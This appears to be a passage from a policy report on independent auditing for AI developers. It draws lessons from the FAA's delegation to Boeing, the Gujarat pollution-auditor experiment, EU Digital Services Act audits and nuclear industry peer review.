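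A concern also has to reach someone with the power and the willingness to act. Several designees questioned MCAS, so timid or incompetent staff don't fully explain the failure. Their questions stayed inside Boeing, where managers had schedules to meet and costs to control. The committee documented four cases in which designees on the 737 MAX failed to represent the FAA's interests, but acknowledged that not all of these cases violated the agency's rules. If designees had been required to report serious disagreements directly to the FAA, staying silent would have been a violation, though the requirement wouldn't have removed the fear of retaliation.

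The regulator then needs enough people who can recognise what matters. Only six of the 24 FAA engineers overseeing Boeing were senior. The inspector general had found in 2015 that the agency, in overseeing designees across the industry, often caught paperwork errors and missed more serious safety problems. In February 2017 three unions objected to an FAA plan that, by their account, would cut engineers' involvement in certification oversight by 60% and rely more on checks afterwards. They argued that an audit months or years later was unlikely to find a dangerous feature, and that many aircraft might already be carrying passengers by then.

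Extra engineers would not help if their managers overruled them to please the company. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, FAA managers did this over the 737 MAX's rudder cables and the 787's lightning protection. In a draft survey from 2020, 56% of staff in the FAA's certification service thought outside influence on the agency was too strong and was affecting safety. Democratic staff wrote the committee's report, and its harsher judgements, such as its charge of "regulatory capture", deserve some caution. But it draws on internal records from both Boeing and the FAA, and the inspector general separately found that Boeing's designees were not independent enough.

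The last safeguard is a penalty large enough to deter violations. In late 2015 Boeing agreed to pay $12 million to settle 13 enforcement cases and investigations, and risked a further $24 million if it broke the agreement. Its gross profits exceeded $80 billion during the years when most of the violations occurred. The settlement also barred the two most senior people in the designee programme from advocating for Boeing, which suggests that the FAA already knew about the conflict of interest while it was certifying the 737 MAX.

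### The safety record

Aviation fatalities fell while manufacturers were checking much of their own work. An FAA fact sheet from August 2018 reported that deaths per 100 million passengers in American commercial aviation had fallen by 95% in 20 years. Between 2010 and 2018, American airlines flew more than 10 million flights a year, and one passenger died in the whole period. If delegation routinely let dangerous designs through, the record would probably be much worse.

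The figures show that delegation can coexist with very safe flying, but not whether giving Boeing 79 tasks was as safe as giving it 28. They cover only American airlines, so they leave out both 737 MAX crashes, even though the FAA had certified the aircraft. They also reflect everything else that makes flying safer, such as pilot training and air traffic control. And the ODA programme was not fully in place until 2009, about halfway through the 20 years.

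Boeing's designees also had detailed public safety rules to apply, which AI largely lacks. An AI developer that monitors itself today would often have to choose the standard and then judge whether it had met it. The aviation record is therefore a poor argument for giving AI companies the same freedom.

### Repairs since 2020

Congress kept delegation but tightened it in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about any system that can change an aircraft's flight path without a command from the crew, including how it can fail. The FAA must approve designees individually, and the Act prohibits supervisors from interfering with their work. Before the agency delegates a finding on a critical design feature, it must check the company's assumptions about how pilots will react. If these rules had applied a decade earlier, Boeing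 would have found it much harder to hide MCAS.

Two months after the Act passed, Peter DeFazio, chair of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2021), promised to push the FAA to implement it "without delay". The inspector general had just reported that the agency still lacked a risk-based approach to overseeing Boeing's designees. Insurance Journal's *Federal Aviation Safety Oversight Remains Weak, Vulnerable, Says Watchdog* (2021) noted that the FAA was also short of engineering resources. According to Gates's *Watchdog highlights ‘weaknesses’ in FAA oversight, urges further reform* (2021), the inspector general's report called for more than the FAA had already done in response to the crashes. The FAA accepted all 14 recommendations. The Department of Transportation OIG lists two as open, including one to update the rule on adding new technology to existing aircraft models,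 where MCAS had exposed a gap.

The Act also ordered an expert review of safety culture and delegation at manufacturers such as Boeing. In February 2024, the panel reported a disconnect between Boeing's senior management and other staff on safety culture. Boeing had reorganised its designee unit, which gave managers fewer opportunities to interfere, but the panel thought retaliation against the unit's staff was still possible, particularly through decisions about pay and furloughs.

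The FAA has also taken back and partly returned a separate power, the authority to issue the airworthiness certificate that each finished aircraft needs before delivery. It stopped Boeing from issuing these certificates for the 737 MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. In 2025 it renewed Boeing's overall delegation for three years, and from late September it let Boeing issue certificates for both aircraft again in alternate weeks. The FAA issues them in the other weeks, which lets inspectors compare the results. Because these certificates concern the condition of individual aircraft leaving the factory, the partial return does not show that Boeing's designees have become better at judging new designs.

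### An internal audit function for AI developers

The nearest proposal for AI is an internal audit function, a team that assesses whether a company's risk management works and reports directly to its board of directors (Schuett, 2023, *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*). Many banks and listed companies have one. Usually, the staff who build and sell products manage the risks first, compliance officers and other specialists support and challenge them, and internal auditors examine the work of both groups.

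The board needs an internal audit team because its non-executive members work part-time and learn most of what they know from executives, who may leave out bad news. If the chief risk officer told the board that a model posed little danger, the head of internal audit would tell it whether the method behind that conclusion was sound. To find out, the auditors could question how the company chose its evaluations, sit in on discussions of the results, commission attempts to break into its systems and check whether it was following its own safety policy. Schuett also suggests that they could be a trusted contact for whistleblowers.

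An internal auditor reporting to the board might have given the Boeing designees who doubted MCAS a way to bypass the programme's managers. But an internal auditor only informs the board and, unlike a designee, makes no findings that count towards a legal approval, so directors who cared more about the launch date could ignore the warning.

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) covers the practical choices and divides the function's possible scope into three levels.

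| Level | What the auditors check | How quickly findings go out of date | Disruption to releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Whether tests for dangerous capabilities are sound and filters block harmful answers | Quickly | High |
| Surrounding systems | Access controls, activity logs, protection of the weights and responses to incidents | More slowly | Medium |
| Governance | Who can approve or stop a release, and whether warnings reach the board | Most slowly | Low |

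Audits of governance alone are the cheapest but also the easiest to fool. Equifax, a credit-reporting company, had documented its risks and incident procedures, but it failed to patch known weaknesses, and attackers exploited them in 2017. A governance audit might have found everything in order. Checks on the surrounding systems would have a better chance of catching such a failure, but they can't establish how dangerous an AI model is or whether its developer should have released it. Gomez and colleagues therefore see value in combining all three levels of audit, although this costs the most.

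They also cite the 737 MAX as a case in which people systematically failed to follow documented procedures. That fits badly with the inspector general's finding that Boeing and the FAA followed the established process. The better lesson from MCAS is that auditors must assess whether the procedures are adequate, as Schuett's definition of internal audit would require.

A developer could employ the auditors, hire an outside firm or combine the two. Employees have better access but less credibility with the public, and if they come from the safety team, they may audit controls they helped to design. An outside firm looks more independent, though the company still pays it and would have to share more secrets with it. Gomez and colleagues favour a permanent head of audit inside the company who brings in outside specialists, and accept that this makes it harder to track who is responsible for what.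 Hiring will be difficult under any arrangement, because few people understand both auditing and advanced AI.

How often to audit is also a compromise. Companies in other industries typically audit high-risk areas once a year, while AI developers release major models roughly every 110 days. Auditing everything more often would take safety staff away from their own work. A focused review after an incident could take six to eight weeks. Automated checks could monitor fast-changing systems continuously, but they would need auditing too.

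Professional standards entitle internal auditors to all the information they need. For a frontier developer, this includes model weights and system logs, which auditors could examine in secure rooms or for a limited time. If the company still refuses access, Gomez and colleagues want auditors to offer only limited assurance and explain what they could not check.

Schuett concedes that internal audit can delay releases and that senior managers often find informal ways to influence nominally independent auditors. He also thinks voluntary adoption will not be enough, and that regulation may eventually need to require internal audit. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI does not require it. Companies that follow the code make someone responsible for assuring the board that their risk management is adequate, but they can choose who. Even a mandatory internal audit team would report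 to the directors, not the public, so both papers treat internal audit as a complement to external auditors.

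## Outsourced monitoring tested: pollution auditors in Gujarat

An outside auditor has no career to protect inside the company it audits, but it may want the company's business again next year. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, on how much this matters and what can be done about it. The experiment changed who chose, paid and checked the auditors of industrial plants.

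### A market for favourable reports

In 1996 the Gujarat High Court ordered plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. The board, which oversees about 20,000 plants, had its own inspectors, but they seemed to be failing. Most of the plants discussed here hired a certified private firm and negotiated the price. The auditor visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and sent a report to both the plant and the board.

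The rules were strict on paper. Audit teams needed a new certificate every two years and could audit at most 15 plants a year, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. An auditor could lose its certificate for filing a false report, and a plant could have its water and electricity cut off if it didn't file a report.

Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (then roughly $480) on average for an audit, but measuring everything properly at a textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were presumably recording readings they had never taken. The board distrusted the reports and gave them only a cursory review. Industry then asked the High Court to scrap the audits because the board wasn't following up on them, but it lost the case.

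### The experiment

The researchers worked with the board on 473 plants, most of them textile factories, around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. They randomly assigned 233 plants to a new system for the 2009 and 2010 audits and left 240 under the old one.

Under the new system, the researchers picked each plant's auditor at random and paid a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the measurements and leave a modest profit. Staff from engineering colleges, which would never audit these plants, came unannounced to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually about ten days after the auditor's visit. Auditors knew the odds of a repeat measurement but not where it would happen.

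In the second year, the researchers also tied auditors' pay to accuracy, judged by how closely their readings matched the repeat measurements. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

Late in the second year, the colleges also repeated measurements at some plants under the old system, where auditors had no warning of a check. The researchers could then compare auditors' reports with a second team's findings in both groups.

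Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter in chimney gas. In the repeat measurements, 59% did. Auditors put 73% of their readings in a narrow band just below the limit, where only 19% of the repeat measurements fell. A reading just below the limit probably attracts less attention than a very low one. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit.

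The new system cut these false reports by about 80%. Some remained, since 39% of the auditors' particulate readings still fell in the band just below the limit, compared with 14% of the repeat measurements. Several audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the share of readings they reported as compliant was 18 percentage points lower at plants under the new one. The improvement therefore can't have come only from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

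About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system than at plants under the old one. Water pollution fell by 0.30 standard deviations, while the fall in air pollution was small enough to be due to chance. A few very dirty plants under the old system account for part of the overall difference, which shrinks to 0.11 when the researchers cap the top 1% of readings. They think the extreme readings were genuine, because those plants had a history of violations and other samples from them were also bad.

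The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. The reductions came from the dirtiest plants. The board threatened closure or cut off a plant's utilities more than 70% of the time when a reading was over ten times the limit, but less than 10% of the time when it was less than 50% over the limit. Better information seems to have reduced pollution mainly where the regulator was likely to punish it.

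Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300 per plant. They warn that their estimate of avoided damage may not fit Gujarat and that their figure for the cost of cutting pollution includes only equipment.

### Why an auditor would lie

A simple model helps explain the results. An auditor that finds a plant has broken the limit and reports it honestly loses whatever it would have earned by pleasing the plant. If it lies, it faces an expected penalty equal to the chance of a repeat check multiplied by the penalty if the check exposes the lie. The auditor does better by lying when the lost earnings would be larger than the expected penalty.

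The numbers below are invented and in arbitrary units of money. A plant that chooses its auditor can withdraw future business worth 80. A plant that can't choose may still offer a secret payment of 50.

| Arrangement | Lost by an honest bad report | Expected penalty for a false good one | More profitable report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant chooses and pays, few checks | 80 | 2% × 300 = 6 | False |
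| Random assignment and pooled pay, few checks | 50 | 2% × 300 = 6 | False |
| Plant chooses and pays, frequent checks | 80 | 20% × 300 = 60 | False |
| Random assignment, pooled pay and frequent checks | 50 | 20% × 300 = 60 | Honest |
| The same, with a higher fee to lose | 50 | 20% × 400 = 80 | Honest |
| The same, with a bonus for accuracy | 50 | 20% × 450 = 90 | Honest |

In this example, random assignment alone fails because the plant can still bribe the auditor, and checks alone fail because a reputation for leniency still brings in customers. The last two changes raise the bribe needed to buy a false report. A secret payment of 70 would be enough in the fourth row but not in the fifth.

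The table leaves out the cost of measuring. An auditor whose fee doesn't cover the work has a reason to invent readings even if nobody offers a bribe. Duflo and colleagues estimate that proper auditing cost an auditor about 26,000 rupees more, while the new system paid only 21,000 more than the old one, so larger profits alone don't explain the auditors' greater honesty.

The table also understates the effect of checks on an auditor with many clients. If an auditor lies about ten plants and each has an independent 20% chance of a repeat measurement, there is an 89% chance that at least one of them will be measured again.

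### Who pays for factory audits

Gujarat might have had unusually bad auditors. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) covers a much wider range of places, with 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009. One large auditing company carried out all the audits. Its auditors checked whether factories followed their customers' rules on matters such as child labour, working hours and emergency exits. Every factory was audited at least twice, so the researchers could compare results from the same factory under different conditions.

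Auditors reported 8% fewer violations when the factory or its agent paid than when the buyer did (5.9 per audit versus 6.5). Teams with a member who had audited the factory before reported 4% fewer. Better-trained and more experienced teams reported more, though the benefit of experience tapered off. All-male teams reported fewer violations than all-female or mixed teams.

This evidence is weaker than the evidence from Gujarat because nobody returned to count the violations that auditors had missed. The researchers controlled for many differences between audits, but a lower count could still sometimes mean that conditions had improved. The effect of payment is also fairly small, possibly because the buyer usually decided which factories to audit and who would pay. A factory that pays for an audit but can't choose the auditor has less influence over the result.

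The finding about returning auditors poses a problem for AI audits, because an auditor may need months to understand a company's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than a year when getting to know a client is expensive. Short and colleagues recommend that auditing firms rotate their staff, which would let a firm keep what it has learned while new people take a fresh look.

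### How far the lesson carries

The researchers tested the Gujarat reforms as a package because they had too few plants to test each one separately. The best evidence on a single component is for the accuracy bonus. When it began, reported pollution at plants under the new system rose by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other plants. This suggests that the bonus made auditors more truthful, but another change at the same time could explain the rise. A government that introduced only pooled payment, or only random assignment, couldn't count on results like Gujarat's.

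Gujarat extended the reforms across the state in 2015. J-PAL, the economists' research network, reports in *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* that software now assigns auditors at random and plants pay a fixed fee. J-PAL also credits the experiment with a 28% cut in air and water pollution, though the effect was uneven. The experiment lasted only two years, and its designers acknowledge that the people doing the repeat checks might eventually collude with the auditors.

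Those checks worked because a second team could sample the same pipe a few days later with the same equipment. Some AI evaluations could become nearly as easy to repeat. In a 2026 pilot, outside evaluators tested a small Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, on a secure server that hid their questions from Google and hid the model's weights from the evaluators. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that the security increased the computing needed by an estimated 5% or less, and that most of the expense came from legal agreements and code review. Once that work is done, a second assessor could presumably rerun a test cheaply.

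Unlike a pollution reading, much of an AI audit cannot be checked by repeating a measurement. Two competent auditors could disagree about whether a company's safety argument is sound or whether its managers discourage bad news. If their pay depended on matching each other, they would have a reason to give the conventional answer. Paying auditors for accuracy therefore suits evaluations with a measurable result better than audits of governance.

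Gujarat also had plenty of auditors. In the first year, 42 firms worked in the sample, and more firms wanted to join the new system than it could use. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* notes that no institution has yet evaluated frontier AI models at scale. If only three assessors were qualified, random assignment would achieve little, and a regulator would hesitate to disqualify one of them for poor work.

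A well-designed audit system can improve accuracy only when plants file reports. Under both the old and new systems, roughly three in ten plants filed no report in a given year. Some had closed or claimed to be exempt, but others risked a penalty.

### Paying AI assessors from a common fund

Proposals to license private AI auditors would typically let developers choose and pay their auditors, as the Institute for Law and AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* points out. Large online platforms in the European Union already pay for their own audits. With a pooled fund, developers would no longer pay their assessors directly.

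*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes that each leading developer contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI to a shared fund. This would be an estimated $10 million to $50 million per company, similar to the average audit fees of large listed American companies. The fund would choose and pay the assessors and rotate them after a set period. An independent non-profit would run it with advice from industry and civil society, partly because competitors who pool money can run into antitrust law. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, would recruit the first members and provide the initial money.

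In the model above, this reduces what assessors lose by reporting bad news but does much less to increase what they lose by filing a false report. The plan calls for eligibility rules, approved methods and the "four-eyes principle", under which a second person reviews important work. It doesn't include random repeat tests or pay linked to accuracy. Adding them would cost more, but without them the fund could pay independent assessors for careless work.

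A fund does not address assessors' shareholdings, their reliance on developers for access, or the possibility of a developer offering them a job. Koivula and Tlaie recognise that funding alone is not enough and want assessors to have a protected channel for reporting interference, with sanctions for companies that retaliate.

The levy could be uneven. A developer that rents computing from a cloud provider may have little capital spending, so it could pay much less than a rival that builds data centres. Charging by total spending on computing, whether rented or owned, would be fairer, but companies might be reluctant to disclose the figures.

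Contributors could also try to shape the standards. Koivula and Tlaie would give industry a say in eligibility rules and methods. The Council on Foreign Relations is stricter. It would use only non-industry money to define what counts as a "safe" or "tested" model, while developers would pay for shared testing tools. That separation seems sensible, because an independent assessor can do little about a standard that is too weak.

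MINT Research reports that Miles Brundage, who heads the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, has suggested either pooled industry funding or a rule that "auditees can pay but not select". The second option is close to what Gujarat adopted in 2015. It doesn't require a shared fund, but someone other than the developer has to choose the auditor and set a fee that covers the work.

Either option would be fragile if it were voluntary. A developer unhappy with its assessor could stop contributing or refuse access, and its rivals might then question why they were still paying. In Gujarat, the regulator informed the plants by letter that they had to use their assigned auditor.

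## Mandatory audits of large online platforms in the European Union

The European Union requires audits of large online platforms but lets the companies choose their auditors, unlike Gujarat, which made its audits more honest partly by taking that choice away from the polluting plants. The Digital Services Act (DSA), a 2022 EU law, governs how online services handle matters such as illegal content, advertising and recommendation algorithms. Its heaviest duties apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. The European Commission, the EU's executive, decides which services qualify and can fine them up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover.

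In August 2026 the Commission added OpenAI's ChatGPT to its list as a search engine (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*), so it will need a yearly audit too. The audited period starts four months after the Commission notifies the company, and the auditor then has a year to finish the report, so the first one on ChatGPT isn't due until about December 2027. It will cover ChatGPT's duties under the DSA, while the EU's powers over general-purpose AI models come from a separate law.

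### What the law requires

Article 37 of the DSA, which Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)* reproduces, requires large online platforms to pay for an audit at least once a year. Deloitte's *Spotlight on Year 1 DSA Audit Outcomes* counts 178 obligations in the first round of audits. Some are as simple as giving users a point of contact. The broadest require a platform to assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as harm to elections, public health or children.

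An auditor must not have sold the company other services related to the audited matters in the 12 months before the audit, and must promise not to do so for 12 months afterwards. It can't audit the same company for more than ten years in a row, and its fee can't depend on the result. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024), which sets detailed rules for these audits, leaves the company to check that its auditor meets these conditions. It also lets the firm that audits the company's accounts do the DSA audit. The conditions should stop auditors from reviewing systems they recently helped to build, but they still leave auditors with an interest in being hired again.

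On paper, auditors have generous access. The company must open its data, computer systems, test environments and premises to them, and make its staff available for questions. It may not influence the auditor's methods or choose its samples. The delegated regulation suggests that auditors test algorithms in simulated environments or on the live service, and that these tests include trying to make the algorithms fail. Few outside evaluators of AI have had comparable access.

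For each duty, the auditor gives a conclusion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". A single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. An auditor that can't reach a conclusion must explain why. The company then has one month to say how it will carry out the auditor's recommendations, or to give reasons for rejecting them and describe any alternative measures it has taken. The auditor can't compel the company to follow its recommendations, but the Commission can use the report in its own enforcement.

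The company must publish the audit report within three months and attach its contract with the auditor, according to EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database. The public version may omit anything that "could reasonably be considered to be confidential", but regulators receive the full report. Officials can therefore see what a platform has withheld from the public, which they can't do when an AI developer redacts a report under a private contract.

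### Three rounds of reports

The first 19 audit reports came out in late 2024. EY, Deloitte and KPMG, three of the four largest accounting firms, wrote 17 of them (Albert, 2025, *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*). FTI Consulting audited X, and Holistic AI, a smaller firm, audited Wikipedia. Many of the platforms already had business relationships with the big accounting firms, according to Tech Policy Press' *5 things to know about the Digital Services Act's first risk assessments*.

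It is hard to tell from a negative audit opinion how badly a platform has done, because one failure among its many duties is enough to produce one. Compact (2026) found that every first-round report except Wikipedia's contained at least one negative conclusion. In the second round, published in late 2025, 19 of 23 services received a negative overall opinion. Stripchat, a pornography site, received the only fully positive one, Snapchat's was positive with comments, and Facebook and Instagram received no overall opinion.

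Results for individual duties are more informative. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) found that the share of positive conclusions rose from 72% in the first round to 79% in the second, while the share of negative ones fell from 11% to 6%. These percentages seem to leave out duties on which auditors reached no conclusion. KPMG sells DSA audits and has an interest in making the system look successful, but anyone can check its counts against the published reports.

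Platforms may have improved, but the auditors' judgements could also have shifted. Wikipedia went from no negative conclusions to the highest share of any service. A change of auditor doesn't explain this, because Albert counts only two services that switched auditors between the rounds, X and AliExpress. Four services also joined the sample in the second round, which makes the averages harder to compare.

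The table gives KPMG's second-round figures for six duties, as percentages of the services covered. Some rows don't add up to 100 because of rounding.

| Duty | Positive | Positive with comments | Negative | No conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assess systemic risks | 32 | 45 | 5 | 18 |
| Reduce those risks | 30 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| Keep the risk-assessment documents | 87 | 9 | 4 | 0 |
| Protect minors | 52 | 24 | 10 | 14 |
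| Report on content moderation | 43 | 30 | 22 | 4 |
| Promptly tell people who report illegal content what the platform decided | 19 | 19 | 43 | 19 |

Auditors probably faulted platforms more often for late notices than for failing to reduce harm to society because a time stamp can prove that a notice was late, while nobody has settled how good a risk assessment has to be. This is more likely than platforms being better at reducing harm than at sending notices on time, and Albert's reading of the first round supports it. Auditors mostly checked whether platforms had documented a process and linked each risk to a countermeasure, and they tended to recommend clearer policies or better paperwork.

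The audits were most useful where auditors could compare a company's statements with its records. Companies had published moderation statistics for years, but outsiders could not verify them. *Beyond Self-Reporting* (Zornetta, 2026) reports that first-round auditors found material inaccuracies in the transparency disclosures of nearly all the platforms. These findings gave good reason to distrust the statistics, even from companies that knew they would be audited.

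### Auditors who decline to judge

In the first round of audits, auditors gave no conclusion on whether AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok had met their main risk duties, because the Commission was investigating the platforms. *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (Holznagel, 2025) lists 14 provisions on which EY gave no conclusion for Facebook and six on which KPMG gave none for TikTok. EY wrote that Facebook's owner, Meta, had cooperated fully with its requests, but that the Commission might hold significant evidence EY had not seen.

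The European Contact Group, the accounting firms' coalition, had recommended withholding conclusions in many such cases. Albert suspects that the firms also fear legal trouble if the Commission later contradicts them. Holznagel argues that Article 37 gives auditors no right to skip a duty because a regulator is investigating it. But the law allows for cases where auditors cannot reach a conclusion, so the dispute is about whether an investigation prevents them from reaching one.

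The firms' argument is weak on that point, because auditors never see all the evidence that might exist and could limit their conclusion to what they have examined. When they decline to give one, the public has no independent judgement on the duties that regulators have most reason to suspect have been breached. According to Albert, the Commission had not formally addressed the practice as of December 2025.

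Auditors continued to leave some areas unassessed in the third round of audits. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) covers the reports available by 1 December 2026. KPMG again declined to assess TikTok's protection of minors, transparency duties and tools for reporting illegal content. Deloitte excluded seven areas for the shopping site Shein, explaining that the Commission's proceedings were confidential. A law on AI audits could prevent such gaps by requiring auditors to give a conclusion on the evidence they have, even while a regulator is investigating.

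### X and its two auditors

X is the clearest case of a platform replacing an auditor that had criticized it, FTI Consulting. The Commission opened an investigation into X in December 2023, but FTI still gave conclusions on the duties under investigation. It was the only first-round auditor to give negative conclusions on the risk duties. FTI found that X had not properly assessed how its recommendation algorithm, moderation, advertising and use of data affected systemic risks. X said it had a separate assessment of the data risks but did not provide it.

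X's policy was to leave more borderline posts up but show them to fewer people. FTI also objected that X counted this policy only as a protection. FTI thought it could create risks as well and expected X to examine both effects.

X refused to implement FTI's recommendations on these duties, arguing that the rules were uncertain and that the Commission might disagree with FTI. For the second round it hired BDO, a member of the European Contact Group. BDO withheld conclusions on duties under investigation. KPMG found no negative conclusion on any individual duty in BDO's report, although BDO gave a negative overall opinion because of the number of open investigations.

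The Commission had been investigating X's compliance with transparency duties since 2023. On 5 December 2025, shortly after BDO's report came out, it fined X €120 million for breaching them. Among other faults, X's public database of advertisements lacked essential data and was hard to access. BDO had not reached a negative conclusion on any of the duties that X was fined for breaching.

The Commission was still investigating X's management of systemic risks, so the fine doesn't confirm FTI's best-known criticisms. Albert's account omits FTI's conclusions about the transparency duties that led to the fine, so it doesn't establish whether the first audit found the same faults. It does show that a company can reject a critical report and hire a more cautious auditor the next year without breaking any rule on rotation.

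Companies that switch auditors don't always get a more lenient one. KPMG audited AliExpress in the first round, but FTI had taken over by 2026. AliExpress rated the risk of fraud on its marketplace as "very low", while FTI concluded that the company had not shown that its measures against illegal, unsafe and suspected counterfeit goods were effective enough. The Commission had already fined AliExpress €550 million over the sale of such products.

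### Who defines compliance

The DSA uses words such as "timely", "frequently" and "proportionate" without giving numbers, and the delegated regulation doesn't supply them either. The regulation instead tells auditors to base their criteria on information from the company, including the benchmarks the company uses to monitor itself. Zornetta reports that before the Commission adopted the rules, major audit firms warned that leaving auditors to define the criteria would make platforms harder to compare and could undermine the auditors' independence.

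In its contract with Meta, EY agreed not to give "opinions of legal interpretation" and left Meta to define ambiguous terms. For instance, the DSA requires platforms to suspend users who "frequently" post clearly illegal content. Meta's threshold on Facebook started at seven infringements in a year, which led to a 24-hour block in the country concerned. Holznagel considers this surprisingly lenient, but he found no case in which EY told Meta that one of its definitions was inadequate. The audit report did, however, disclose the threshold to the public.

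Holznagel thinks auditors should interpret the law themselves, even if they sometimes disagree. FTI partly did this at X, using readability tests to judge whether the terms of service were clear. But a company's result could then depend on which firm it hired, giving it another reason to shop around. Guidance from the regulator would reduce that problem. The Commission published guidelines on protecting minors in July 2025, and Scott and Jahangir found that most companies measured themselves against them in the third round. FTI judged Pornhub non-compliant with its duty to protect minors for the second year in a row, rejecting its argument that checking every visitor's age would push adults towards less safe sites.

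Auditors were even more cautious about algorithms. EY stated that it gave no assurance on the "design, operation, and monitoring" of YouTube's algorithmic systems, and KPMG and Deloitte included similar statements in their reports on TikTok and LinkedIn. EY did inspect documentation and code for YouTube's recommendation system, and confirmed that the main factors matched the public description. This was a substantive check, but it didn't establish whether the system spreads disinformation or encourages compulsive use. The equivalent in AI would be confirming that a developer described a model accurately without testing whether the model is dangerous.

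The auditors could have done more with the access they had. Facebook and Instagram must offer a feed that isn't based on profiling the user. Campaign groups complained that the platforms didn't keep this setting on after users chose it. A tester with a phone could have noticed the problem, but according to Holznagel, EY didn't raise it. The delegated regulation partly explains such omissions, since it always requires analysis of a company's compliance but requires direct tests of algorithms only when the auditor has reasonable doubts or thinks the tests are necessary.

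Readers often can't tell how thorough an audit was. Auditors can test a company's internal controls, such as its procedure for answering complaints, or examine the results by checking a sample of complaints. KPMG found that in some reports, auditors didn't consistently state which approach they had used for each duty. Albert notes that researchers have repeatedly struggled to work out the methods and evidence behind auditors' conclusions. Researchers depend on the public versions of audit reports, as *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) did when it studied four reports on large social media platforms. Redactions can remove evidence from these versions, but even a complete report would be of limited use if the auditor had described its tests vaguely.

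The Commission has answered some of these criticisms in its rules, which require standard templates, a justification for each sample and a description of the tests. It also describes audits as "one among several sources of information" for regulators, so a lenient report doesn't prevent a fine. This is a fair reply where the regulator can investigate for itself, but that is less certain for AI.

### Researchers as a second check

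Article 40 of the DSA also lets outside researchers vetted by a regulator obtain non-public data from platforms to study systemic risks. *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) contrasts this externally led process with the audits that companies commission. The researchers choose their own questions, are not hired or paid by the platform, and must publish their results.

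Suppose an auditor confirms that a platform has a policy against recommending self-harm videos to teenagers. A vetted researcher could use the platform's recommendation data to find out whether teenagers saw such videos anyway. Unlike the auditor, the researcher could not normally interview the company's engineers or examine its decision-making, and would give no formal opinion on compliance. Together, the auditor and researcher could compare the platform's procedures with its effects.

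The delegated regulation allows auditors to use vetted researchers' published work when they assess how a platform handles risks. Holznagel goes further and argues that outside research should raise the reasonable doubts that oblige auditors to test an algorithm. If auditors accepted this, a platform couldn't avoid scrutiny of a known problem by hiring an audit firm that doesn't look for problems itself.

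This second check depends on platforms providing the data, a duty that auditors must also examine. KPMG found no negative conclusions on Article 40 in the second round, but noted that auditors had done little testing and that investigations had again limited their conclusions. In the first round, EY and KPMG declined to judge whether Facebook and TikTok were giving researchers proper access to publicly available data.

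## Industry-run oversight: nuclear peer review and the proposed FINRA for AI

The accounting firms that audit online platforms in the EU had to learn how those platforms work. An industry that oversees itself already employs people with that knowledge, but they may be lenient with colleagues or use the rules against rivals. American nuclear operators and stockbrokers have run their own oversight bodies for decades, and in July 2026 the head of Google DeepMind proposed one for AI.

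### How nuclear operators inspect one another

In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio. The operators misread the problem at first but stopped the leak in time. News of the incident never reached the operators of Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, where a similar valve stuck open on 28 March 1979 and part of the reactor core melted. A presidential commission urged the industry to set and police its own safety standards, and that December the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Every company that runs a commercial reactor in the United States belongs to INPO and pays dues.

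INPO visits each plant about every two years. A team of roughly 20 people, including engineers and managers on loan from other utilities, spends about two weeks watching crews at work, reading records and interviewing staff. They judge the plant against INPO's own standards, which exceed the legal minimum. A shift supervisor from another plant is hard to mislead and brings useful ideas back to their own plant. INPO discusses the findings with the plant's managers and rates the plant overall from 1 (best) to 5.

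Joseph Rees, a scholar of regulation, studied the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) for his book *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). He describes annual meetings at which INPO's president showed the assembled chief executives how each plant had scored, by name, so they all saw whose plants had done badly. A poor rating can also raise a utility's insurance premiums. The utilities own a mutual company that insures their plants, and it requires INPO membership and considers the ratings when it sets premiums.

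The public sees almost none of this because INPO keeps its evaluations confidential so that plant staff will speak frankly. The federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), can read them but doesn't publish them. A campaign group sued for INPO reports that the NRC held, but in 1992 a federal appeals court let the agency keep them secret. The court reasoned that INPO had supplied the reports voluntarily and did not normally release such material. People who live near a reactor therefore have to rely on the NRC's own published inspections.

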